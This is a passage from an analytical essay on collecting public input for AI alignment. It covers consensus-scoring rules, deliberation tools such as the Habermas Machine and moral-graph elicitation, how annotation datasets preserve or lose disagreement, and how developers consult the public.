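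Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that bridging tends to favour "vague or vapid" comments, and cite the principle that tells a model to choose the response with the most good qualities. They also question whether two people who vote for the same comment hold the same value. One person who wants an AI to "do the right thing" may be thinking of honesty, and another of religious teaching. The paper is a little unfair to the 2023 exercise, because its list of the shared values the exercise found includes "The AI should not give advice", which participants rejected. But the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders also agreed more readily on abstractions than on specific demands.

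### Three rules, three winners

How much agreement an exercise finds also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one group contains 70% of participants and another 30%, and they vote on three statements about how a chatbot should behave:

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Total approval | Product (GAC) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite sources | 100% | 70% | 91% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
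| Give both sides | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Be patient | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Each rule gives a different winner. "Cite sources" has the highest total approval because the dissenters in the smaller group are only 9% of all participants. "Give both sides" has the highest product because extra support in the larger group makes up for slightly less in the smaller one. "Be patient" wins under the minimum rule, where extra support in one group can't make up for less in the other.

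The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows, even if every group is equally enthusiastic:

| Number of groups | GAC when 88% of each group agrees | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 94% |

With the 2023 cut-off of 0.723, a statement that 88% of each group supports passes if the software finds two groups and fails if it finds three. The lowest support in any group is 0.88 in both cases. Huang and colleagues set their cut-off by counting ideas, so a third group would have lowered the cut-off along with the scores. But 0.723 is not suitable as a general standard of consensus for other exercises.

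The number of groups can change the ranking too. Suppose a fourth statement, "admit mistakes", has 84% support in the larger group and 92% in the smaller. Its GAC is 0.773, just ahead of "give both sides" at 0.765. If the software splits the larger group into two halves that vote identically, "admit mistakes" falls to 0.65 and "give both sides" to 0.69. The order reverses because the product now counts the larger group's opinion twice.

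Splitting a group can lower the minimum support across groups only if the two halves differ in their support. For example, splitting a group with 88% support into halves with 96% and 80% brings the minimum down to 80%. Chance also lowers the observed minimum. If organisers check 20 separate groups of 100 people, and true support is 88% in all of them, the lowest figure they observe will typically be about 82%.

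### Which groups have to agree

The same votes can show agreement across demographic groups and disagreement across opinion groups. Suppose one opinion group contains 60% of participants and a second contains the rest, and that 95% of the first group and 7.5% of the second support a statement. Overall support is then 60%. If men and women, young and old, and every other recorded demographic group contain the same mix of opinions, support is also 60% in each of them. The lowest support in any group is therefore 60% when participants are grouped by demographics and 7.5% when they are grouped by opinion. A rule that requires more than half of every demographic group would accept the statement, although the two opinion groups disagree sharply about it.

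Grouping people by opinion can also hide objections, such as those of wheelchair users who are spread evenly between two blocs. The groups depend on which statements people can vote on. If moderators remove every statement about abortion, the votes can't show a division over it, and a statement can score well without bridging that division.

Organisers should choose between opinion groups and demographic groups according to the claim they want to make. Agreement across opinion groups is better evidence that people on different sides of the main dispute agree, while agreement across demographic groups is better evidence that no recorded community has been outvoted. With either method, organisers should still ask about any attitude that obviously bears on the subject. Support for the 2023 medical policy, for example, was much lower among people worried about AI than in any recorded demographic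 group.

### From principles to cases

People can accept a rule and still disagree about what it requires. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of Wikipedia editors, who share a written policy on vandalism but interpret it differently when they judge particular edits. The researchers built a website that separates disagreement about a policy's wording from disagreement about how to handle a case. Users vote on whether to allow specific cases, regardless of the current policy, and the site flags any policy that conflicts with the majority vote on a case.

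In a test of PolicyCraft, 68 students in two university classes wrote rules on using generative AI in coursework. Some used PolicyCraft, which organises discussion around cases, and others used a similar site that did not. In one class, 74% of the policies written with PolicyCraft won majority support, compared with 23% of the others. In the second class, the figures were 73% and 37%. Votes on the PolicyCraft policies were also less evenly split.

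For example, one policy let students use AI to brainstorm, as long as the ideas ultimately came from the students. A student then added a case they thought the policy would wrongly forbid, other students agreed that it should be allowed, and one of them rewrote the policy.

These results count against the idea that people agree only on vague policies, because both instructors found the PolicyCraft policies more closely tied to specific uses of AI. But the votes also give the critics some support, since a policy on the comparison site calling AI a tool and not a substitute passed 16 to 0, while a PolicyCraft rule requiring students to submit their chat logs lost 13 to 4. The study was small, outside raters saw no significant difference in quality, and Kuo and colleagues did not check whether students who had voted for the same policy would apply it to new cases in the same way.

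*Case Repositories* (2023) proposes making cases part of the alignment target. Researchers would collect questions that people might ask an AI, have experts identify the features that matter, use a language model to generate variations, and ask the public to judge them. The judgements would serve as precedents. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, people may agree on particular cases even where they can't agree on a principle. Two people might both want a chatbot to give a frightened teenager a clinic's phone number, one to respect her autonomy and the other to keep her safe.

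High agreement on cases means little if the cases are easy. *Botender* (2025), a study of how communities design chatbots together, notes that the most useful cases for refining a principle are often those that conflict with it or divide the people judging them.

### Moral graphs

Klingefjord and colleagues try to find the values behind people's slogans. In their method, moral-graph elicitation, a chatbot asks a person what they would pay attention to when responding to a difficult request, then turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of those considerations. Someone who starts with "abortion is murder" might end up with a card about helping a person find advice from people with more life experience.

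Participants then read software-generated stories about fictional people who move from one value to another, and judge whether the person in each story became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, then ranks the values, giving a value more credit when it is judged wiser than another highly ranked value.

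The trial involved 500 Americans and three requests: a Christian girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about a disobedient child, and a question about the weapons rioters carried on 6 January 2021. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers left out the roughly 4% of conflicts they could not resolve. Of the participants shown where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair, even if others had judged a different value wiser.

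That is impressive for a process that included abortion, but there are reasons for caution. GPT-4 wrote the stories with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of model bias. Researchers could test for this by writing an equally persuasive story for the reverse change and seeing whether participants rejected it. In the fairness question, each person also saw one value ranked above theirs and one ranked below, which may have made the result easier to accept.

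Participants chose values from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and values from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice on abortion from advice on homework, which is close to their own complaint about bridging.

People agreed mostly on how an adviser should behave. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights can both want a chatbot to help a girl think clearly while disagreeing completely about whether she should have an abortion. This narrower agreement may be enough for a chatbot.

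### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, writes new statements for a group to endorse instead of choosing among those its members wrote. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

In a typical session, about five people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted 16 group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule that isn't distorted by near-identical statements then used the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system repeated this to produce several statements for the group to rank. Participants wrote criticisms of the one they ranked highest, and the system used these criticisms to write revised versions.

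In 75 other groups, a sixth member was trained as the mediator and promised a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is only weak evidence about how the machine compares with professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

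Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average after mediation. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals roughly one net change of side in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

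The study also had a control that the trials of democratic policy development lacked. Another 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their scores did not change, so seeing what others thought was not enough to reduce division. But reducing it may not require AI, because opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won.

Participants' own reports are harder to interpret. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view had not changed, yet in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original text did. If both figures cover the same rounds, participants gave both answers in at least 26.9% of them. The machine may have put those people's opinions into better words, or it may have written something that people with different opinions could each read as their own. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may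 endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, which is a kind of agreement, but not on the question itself.

On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view. The researchers used a language model to place each text on a line from "agree" to "disagree". They estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the majority side gained members more often, in 29–32% of rounds compared with 20–26% for the minority side. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of their statements leaned that way.

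Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Groups tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions, though the evidence was marginal for three of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Support for easier asylum rose from 39% to 51%, but about half the participants still did not favour it. Opinions on Brexit did not change, so mediation did not always produce agreement.

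### Criticism and later evidence

Many critics object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement, keeps people apart, and reduces their role to writing and rating opinions. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Habermas said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025).

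Some of the machine's developers warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that using the method on large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. Participants could inspect the statement at every stage, but the developers have not yet shown that this staged method works.

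No independent team appears to have repeated the original experiments with new participants, although related studies test parts of the argument. Minorities may not be treated as generously at scale. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models by having them summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. The models did not use the Habermas Machine's simulated vote, which might have improved how they represented minorities.

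Including a minority's view in the text also doesn't guarantee that others take it seriously. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three senior members and one junior member. When an AI system relayed the junior members' opinions anonymously, the senior members discounted them as machine-written, and the junior members felt ignored.

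Ordinary discussion may reduce disagreement more than the Habermas Machine's control groups suggest, since their members only read and rated opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that the gap between each group's most extreme opinions narrowed after discussion in every condition. It narrowed by 0.37 points on the study's scale in the control condition and by 0.56 among people who had first reflected with an AI's guidance.

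Simulating participants would be a poor substitute for a replication with people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the initial answers from 100 groups of people who had worked on a logic puzzle. Even after adjustments for differences in how people and agents took part, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. The agents' consensus also did not indicate whether the group was right.

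### How to tell real agreement from verbal agreement

A quick way to check whether agreement on a statement is informative is to ask whether anybody would defend the opposite. Nobody wants a chatbot to choose the response with the fewest good qualities, so a developer learns almost nothing from support for choosing the response with the most. Support for the public's principle that a chatbot should be as unbiased as possible on every topic is more informative, because some people would like a chatbot that takes their side.

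A stronger test would use cases that participants hadn't seen when they voted. Researchers could take people from each group who endorsed a principle, show them pairs of responses, and ask which response follows the principle and which they prefer. If people disagree about which response follows the principle, its wording is unclear. If they agree on that but prefer different responses, some of them endorsed a principle that they don't want applied.

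People can agree on the wording of a principle but disagree about how to apply it, even when its GAC is high. Suppose 90% of each of two opinion groups endorse a principle, giving it a GAC of 0.81. On the test cases, 80% of the endorsers in one group prefer the first response, compared with 30% in the other. If one endorser were picked at random from each group, the two would prefer the same response only 38% of the time, less often than if they had each tossed a coin.

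Researchers should also repeat the test a few weeks later, after participants have heard the best objections, and include cases where following the principle means giving up something else they value. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports using AI in public deliberation, similarly recommends that evaluations measure the quality of deliberation instead of users' satisfaction.

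## Can a dataset record disagreement?

A bridging score or a jury can reflect a disagreement only if somebody has recorded it. Much of what people think is lost before it reaches a model's training data, and later steps can't recover it.

### From a view to a training example

Suppose a pregnant woman who observes Ramadan compares two chatbot replies to a question about fasting. She thinks both are poor but slightly prefers the one that suggests talking to a midwife, because the other treats the fast as foolish. If she has to pick one, the dataset will record her choice but not her low opinion of both replies, how weak her preference was, or her reason for it.

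Letting people decline to choose can change the results considerably. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports on a workshop in which residents compared two versions of an image generator, one of them trained on local preferences about public spaces. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the trained version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Without the neutral answers, the trained version wins 70–30. If the neutral judges had been forced to choose and had picked at random, it would have won by about 60–40. A city given only one of these figures would not know that more than half the judgements expressed no preference.

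Rating scales lose information when researchers simplify them. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) used a hate speech dataset whose annotators could answer "hateful", "not hateful" or "unclear". Removing the "unclear" answers cut the median level of disagreement to 7.7% of its original value. The cut-off also matters. For jury learning, Gordon and colleagues counted a rating of 1 or more as toxic. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used the same ratings but counted only ratings of 2 or more as toxic. A comment that all five annotators rated 1 would be unanimously toxic under the first rule and unanimously non-toxic under the second.

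Few people see each item; the hate speech dataset averages 2.7 labels per comment. Even if five randomly chosen annotators labeled each comment, about 53% of comments would have no label from a group that makes up 12% of annotators. Each annotator also sees few items. If 2% of comments concern religion and pregnancy, the woman in the example has a two-in-three chance of seeing none of them in 20 random comments. The dataset would then contain no sign that she sees such comments differently. And if the dataset doesn't record who gave each label, an analyst can't tell whether the same few people dissent every time or different people dissent on each item.

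Merging the labels removes most of the disagreement that is left, and an average can hide as much of it as a majority vote. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. The average was the same for both sexes, but the men all chose the second or third point on a five-point scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive.

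### Two populations with identical votes

Even unlimited pairwise votes can fail to show how a population is divided. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so their vote totals can't distinguish them.

| Question | Polarised population | Evenly mixed population |
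|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A or C? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| B or C? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Which of the three is best? | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | 33% each |

Only one of these populations has two opposing camps, but a Bradley–Terry model would give A, B and C equal scores in both. The developer would never learn that in the polarised population B is everybody's second choice. That could make B a good compromise or an answer that nobody wants.

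*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of populations to introduce the plurality matrix. For every set of two or more options, the matrix gives the share of people who would rank each option first within that set. Pairwise comparisons fill in only the rows for sets of two, so they leave out the last row of the table above, which is for a set of three.

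That extra row is enough to calculate how much an option's rank varies from person to person. With three options, their formula for the variance of A's rank becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})+p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})+2\,(p_{ABC}-p_{AB}\,p_{AC})$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the share of people who prefer A to B, $p_{AC}$ the share who prefer A to C, and $p_{ABC}$ the share who rank A first of the three. In both populations, the first two terms add up to 0.5. In the polarised one, the last term is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, so the variance is 1. In the mixed one it is about 0.17, so the variance is about 0.67. The same calculation for B in the polarised population gives zero, because everybody ranks it second.

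Three-way questions can also miss disagreement. If 19% of people rank one of 15 options first, 19% rank it last and 62% place it exactly in the middle, its rank has about the same variance, 18.7, as it would if people ranked the options at random. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that asking about larger sets never fully solves this, because for any set size there are two different populations that only questions about even larger sets can tell apart.

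Pairwise votes are sufficient if the population has a known structure. One such structure is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings, but it implies that a third of the polarised population would put B first, when nobody would. In another, everyone judges the options by their position on a single line, such as from cautious to bold, and likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The polarised population fits this structure if B lies between A and C, and a researcher who knew that in advance could work out from the pairwise votes that B has no first-choice support. Ouaguenouni and colleagues note that researchers rarely know the line beforehand.

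The extra information is simple for each person to provide. They compare A with B, then compare the winner with C. Both answers must come from the same person, so separate comparisons from different people aren't enough. InstructGPT's rankings linked comparisons this way, but most prompts had only one annotator, so the rankings couldn't show how a population divides.

The main obstacle is the number of people required. By the paper's formula, estimating every pairwise share among ten options to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 74,000 people who each make one comparison. Estimating every three-way share takes about 230,000 people who each make two comparisons. These are cautious upper estimates, but they apply to one question with ten possible answers, and a training set has thousands of prompts. The method therefore suits a public consultation on a short list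 of policies better than routine preference collection. It also assumes that voters make no mistakes, so it cannot distinguish a crowd clicking at random from an evenly mixed population.

### Telling error from difference

The most direct way to measure mistakes is to give people the same item twice. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

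A simple model shows what such a figure implies. Assume that each person has a settled yes-or-no view of every item but sometimes records the wrong answer. An error rate of about 15% would make people contradict themselves in 25% of repeats. Two people with the same view would then also give different labels 25% of the time, and two people with opposite views would do so 75% of the time. If a share $q$ of pairs truly disagree, the observed rate of disagreement is

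$$D=0.25\,(1-q)+0.75\,q=0.25+0.5\,q$$

Annotators in the jury learning data disagreed 35.9% of the time. If the 25% figure applied to them, only about 22% of pairs would truly disagree. That figure comes from other tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that error can account for much of what looks like a clash of values. Repeat labels can also mislead, because people who remember their first answer will seem more reliable than they are, and people who are torn will seem careless.

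Researchers can also estimate each annotator's reliability without repeats. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 assumes that every item has one true label. It estimates the labels, calculates how often each annotator departs from them, then re-estimates the labels with more weight on reliable annotators, and continues until the estimates stop changing. This works well for spotting people who click at random. But if a minority consistently reads certain comments differently, the method treats its members as unreliable. In the simplest version, a vote from an annotator with an estimated accuracy of 90% counts more than five times as much as a vote from one with 60%. The method can therefore give a minority even less influence than a plain majority vote would.

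Annotator-level models, such as the one behind jury learning, don't assume that each item has one correct label. If such a model can predict someone's dissent on new items, the dissent isn't random, but it could still be a consistent mistake, such as misreading the instructions or marking everything "toxic" to finish sooner. Xu and Jurgens describe an intermediate method, NUTMEG, which estimates each annotator's competence and a separate answer for each demographic group. This protects a group from being outvoted by others, but dissenters within the group can still be outvoted by its other members.

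Bell and colleagues found that written reasons can settle cases that numbers can't. "I thought the reply was addressed to a child" points to a misreading, while "it mocks people who fast" points to a difference in values. But writing reasons takes time, and people may give a plausible reason that had little to do with their choice.

Discussion can also help show whether a disagreement comes from error, since people often correct misunderstandings when they talk. In one of the Montreal studies that Mushkani describes, 28 residents took part in interviews, rated and ranked images of streets, and discussed them in small groups. Discussion brought their judgements closer on some criteria but did not end the disagreement. Disagreement that remains after discussion is less likely to be error, although some of the agreement may come from quieter members giving way.

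None of these methods shows who is right. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. If the community members know what the words mean, the academics are wrong, even if they are consistent, confident and in the majority.

### Can demographics stand in for views?

Developers cannot ask every group about every item, so they would like to predict the missing labels from people's traits. This risks the ecological fallacy, the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

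Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic information improves predictions of individual annotators' labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 annotators had given to 22,360 comments. Their basic model had a shared text encoder and a separate final layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, and a third did the same with randomly assigned groups. They scored each version by macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on toxic and non-toxic labels. For women, the scores were 62.2 for the basic model, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. No difference was statistically significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. But every model was trained on each annotator's own labels, so the experiment shows only that demographics added nothing to what the models learned from those labels.

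In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets containing 147,648 labels from 2,614 people, on subjects such as politeness, offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's labels from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and from the text plus an arbitrary number identifying the annotator. On new texts labelled by annotators seen in training, the demographic details helped a little and the number helped much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For annotators not seen in training, demographic details barely helped.

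The small gain for familiar annotators was largest for people whose combination of traits was unique in the test set, and there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. So the model had been using combinations such as "Hispanic woman, 40 to 44, college degree" to identify individual annotators.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) seem to have found the opposite. They too used the toxicity ratings from the jury learning research, and described each annotator to a language model in a sentence or two. The average error in predicting a rating fell from 0.88 with the text alone to 0.79 with the annotator's demographics added, and to 0.69 with both demographics and answers to a short survey about online life. Adding only a number identifying the annotator to the text raised the error to 0.92.

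Two details explain much of the conflict. The researchers split the data by comment, so almost all the test annotators would also have appeared in training. And fewer than 9% of the profiles belonged to more than one person, so a full profile could identify an individual annotator here as well. The ID number probably did badly because, as the researchers suggest, their model handled meaningless digits poorly. Identity did help jury learning, which used annotator embeddings instead.

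Cai and Zafarani tested when demographic information helps a classifier. They split a hate speech dataset at random 1,400 times, always testing on new comments and new annotators, and compared classifiers with and without the information. It helped most when annotators had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. It also helped more when there was more training data and when the test included combinations of traits seen in training. They then built a classifier that makes a prediction from the text and adjusts it using demographics, mainly when the first prediction is uncertain. With one text model, this raised the AUC on the hate speech data from 0.871 to 0.874. On a smaller dataset about offensiveness, chosen to include contentious comments, the AUC rose from 0.716 to 0.757. The smaller dataset had too few annotators to reserve some for testing,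 so the larger gain may again come partly from recognising individual annotators.

| Test | Were the annotators familiar from training? | Effect of adding demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, each with their own layer | No significant gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Small gain, mostly for unique profiles |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | No | Negligible gain |
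| Fleisig and colleagues | Almost all | Error down from 0.88 to 0.79 |
| Cai and Zafarani, hate speech | No | AUC up by 0.003 |
| Cai and Zafarani, offensiveness | Yes | AUC up by 0.042 |

The results are fairly consistent when arranged this way. Demographics are weak predictors of how a stranger will rate an ordinary comment. They are better predictors for contentious comments, and Cai and Zafarani found that real traits were better than shuffled ones at predicting which of two annotators would call a comment hateful. Group differences appear to be strongest when the text concerns the group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. A broad sample contains few such comments, which lowers the average benefit of using demographics to predict ratings.

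Asking annotators for their opinions can be as useful as recording their demographic traits. In the experiments by Fleisig and colleagues, the most useful single fact for predicting annotators' ratings was whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, followed by race. Predictions based on those two facts and the kinds of social media a person used had the same error, 0.79, as predictions based on the full set of demographics.

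Raters' traits remain useful for checking who was asked. Fleisig and colleagues trained a second model to guess which group a comment targeted, so that they could predict how that group's members would rate it. The model named exactly the right groups for 58 of 100 comments. The combined system predicted the targeted group's average rating with an error of 0.59, down from 0.76, which was enough to flag comments for a closer look. They recommend using the system to decide where to collect more data from a community, not as a substitute for asking its members.

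### Telling a model to answer as somebody else

The easiest approach is to instruct a language model, without further training, to answer as, say, a Black woman would. Occhipinti and colleagues tried this with 23 open-weight models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared the models' predictions with 43,402 judgements by 971 people, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that reflects the whole spread of ratings. When the prompt included no demographic profile, the predictions of every instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) were closer to the ratings of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators.

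Adding a profile to those models made little difference on average, but similarity rose slightly for White people and for men, and fell for women and for Black and Asian people. The largest drop was on offensiveness, where telling the models to answer as a Black woman lowered similarity to Black women's actual ratings by 0.087. The models exaggerated how far groups differed from the average. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the general average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly at the average, but their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

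Models that had only learned to predict text improved for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning introduces the stereotypes. The loss was mostly confined to offensiveness. The exact figures are uncertain because each group gave only a few ratings per text.

More detailed profiles don't solve the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five tasks with five small models. Agreement with annotators usually peaked at one to three traits. On toxicity, for example, Mistral-7B's agreement score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave sexual orientation and politics. Listing all eight traits was never the best choice. That comparison is a little unfair because there are 28 possible pairs and only one full set, so pairs had many more chances to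 score well by luck. But luck can't explain why agreement peaked at so few traits, since there are even more ways to choose four. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile.

### What three datasets kept

Researchers who want to preserve disagreement have to decide how to allocate their labels. DICES-350, PRISM and Community Alignment reflect three different choices. DICES-350 is the chatbot safety dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues included in their 2025 study. Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024, and researchers at Meta released Community Alignment in 2025.

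| | DICES-350 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 104 in the United States | 1,500 from 75 countries | More than 3,000 in five countries |
| Material | 350 chatbot conversations | 8,011 conversations that the participants held with 21 models | Nearly 200,000 comparisons |
| People per item | 104 | One | At least ten for about 2,500 prompts, fewer for the rest |
| Form of answer | Yes, no or unsure | Score from 1 to 100 | Choice among four responses |
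| Also kept | Age, gender, race and education | Background, survey answers and written feedback | Background and some written explanations |

DICES-350 gives by far the clearest view of how people divide over a particular conversation. With 104 raters, an even split has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But a group that makes up 12% of the raters has only about 12 members, so its margin is 28 points. The same 36,400 ratings could have covered 7,280 conversations with five raters each, which would be more useful for training a model but much less useful for studying disagreement.

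PRISM records more about each person and lets people raise subjects that matter to them, but they seldom judge the same replies. If a Kenyan participant scores a reply about land rights at 40 and a Chilean scores a reply about pensions at 80, the difference could come from the people, the questions or the replies.

Community Alignment falls between the two. Disagreement can be lost before anyone is asked, because if all the candidate replies express much the same values, people who hold different values have no way to show it. Community Alignment therefore had the model write deliberately varied replies. This makes disagreement easier to see, but the amount of disagreement in the data also depends partly on how the replies were chosen.

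### Whose labels to buy

A developer with a fixed budget could let an AI model guess most people's preferences and pay for human labels only where the guesses are likely to be wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, work out how to choose. They estimate the value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ as roughly

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

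Here $s_{ij}$ is the expected error in the AI's guess and $M$ is the number of comparisons per person. $U_i$ measures how accurately the training data already represent that person, from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. The developer can raise $w_i$ to prioritize a chosen group and lower $\rho$ to prioritize whoever is worst represented. With $\rho=1$, equal improvements count equally. With $\rho=-5$, an improvement for someone whose $U_i$ is 0.6 counts about four times as much as the same improvement at 0.9.

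In tests on synthetic personas, collecting 20% of the labels this way gave 75–86% of the improvement in predicting preferences that came from collecting all of them. Choosing the comparisons the AI was least certain about gave 40–49%.

With $\rho=1$, prioritizing a randomly chosen tenth of the personas by doubling their weight made their data 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate, but it used more than a third of the budget and left everyone else worse represented. The effect on the trained models was much smaller. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four priority settings, each measure of how well the model predicted familiar personas' preferences varied by at most 0.13 points.

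The method estimates the AI's errors by comparing its guesses with those of other AI models, so it can't detect a mistake that they all share. Simulated people may not reveal this weakness. If every model assigns a 90% probability to a person preferring one reply, the estimated error is 0.09. If the person prefers the other, the true error is 0.81, and the developer may never ask them. The models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested leaned towards the same groups, so models may well share such mistakes. Using part of the budget for randomly chosen people and questions would help to uncover these mistakes.

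Keeping individual labels also puts annotators' privacy at risk, because the details used to distinguish them in a model can also reveal their identities to strangers. Fleisig and colleagues add that members of a persecuted group may be unsafe if they identify themselves at all. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) proposes a model of group disagreement that needs only each annotator's group membership. The plurality matrix needs even less information, because it stores only the shares of a population. Both options omit the individual histories that best predicted people's labels.

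People also change their minds, but their old labels stay in the dataset. Freedman's proposal to retire a jury's oldest members deals with this by replacing people, but a developer could also ask some of the same people again. If they contradict themselves in 25% of repeats after a day and 35% after a year, the formula for repeat labels implies that about 20% of their views have changed and the rest of the inconsistency is error. To calculate this, the developer has to date every label and keep a way of contacting the person who gave it, but a developer concerned about privacy would want to delete that information.

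## Who decides what is done with public input?

A developer can ask thousands of people how a model should behave, record every answer accurately, and then do what it had already planned. Participants have authority only if the developer must act on their decision or meet an agreed condition before overruling it. OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted the public several times since 2023 but have kept the final decision for themselves.

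### OpenAI's 2023 grants

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which supported ten teams in 2023, including the one behind democratic policy development. The company also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public discuss what they want from AI. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes the first assembly, held in June 2023, which produced a ranked list of the risks that most concerned Americans. The organisers expected the list to inform how developers test models and decide when to release them.

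Another of the ten grants went to the British think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a community that had worked on Taiwan's Uber dispute. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes their project, which recruited 528 people internationally, 327 young people and 212 people in Taiwan. Participants used Polis to say which questions about AI governance mattered most. Researchers and language models summarised the votes, and a contentious topic went to a second round. The summaries then went to OpenAI, the participants and the public. The team called the process "recursive" because the results of each round were meant to feed into later ones.

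The international group reached at least 70% agreement on 307 of 389 statements about priorities. In the second round, people divided over whether an AI's answers about subjects such as women's rights should depend on local law and culture. They voted 195 to 74 against having ChatGPT follow the laws of a country that does not respect human rights, but 144 to 106 in favour of having AI tools reflect religious traditions in very religious countries. A developer would struggle to honour both votes where religious tradition restricts women's rights.

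About half the international participants lived in the United Kingdom, and about half worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues followed vTaiwan's practice of making sure that people with a stake in an issue take part, rather than aiming for a representative sample. A more serious departure from vTaiwan's practice was that nobody had agreed to decide anything at the end, a role that parliament has traditionally filled in Taiwan. They concluded that future deliberations need a clear connection to an outcome that matters to participants, such as a specific decision or a law.

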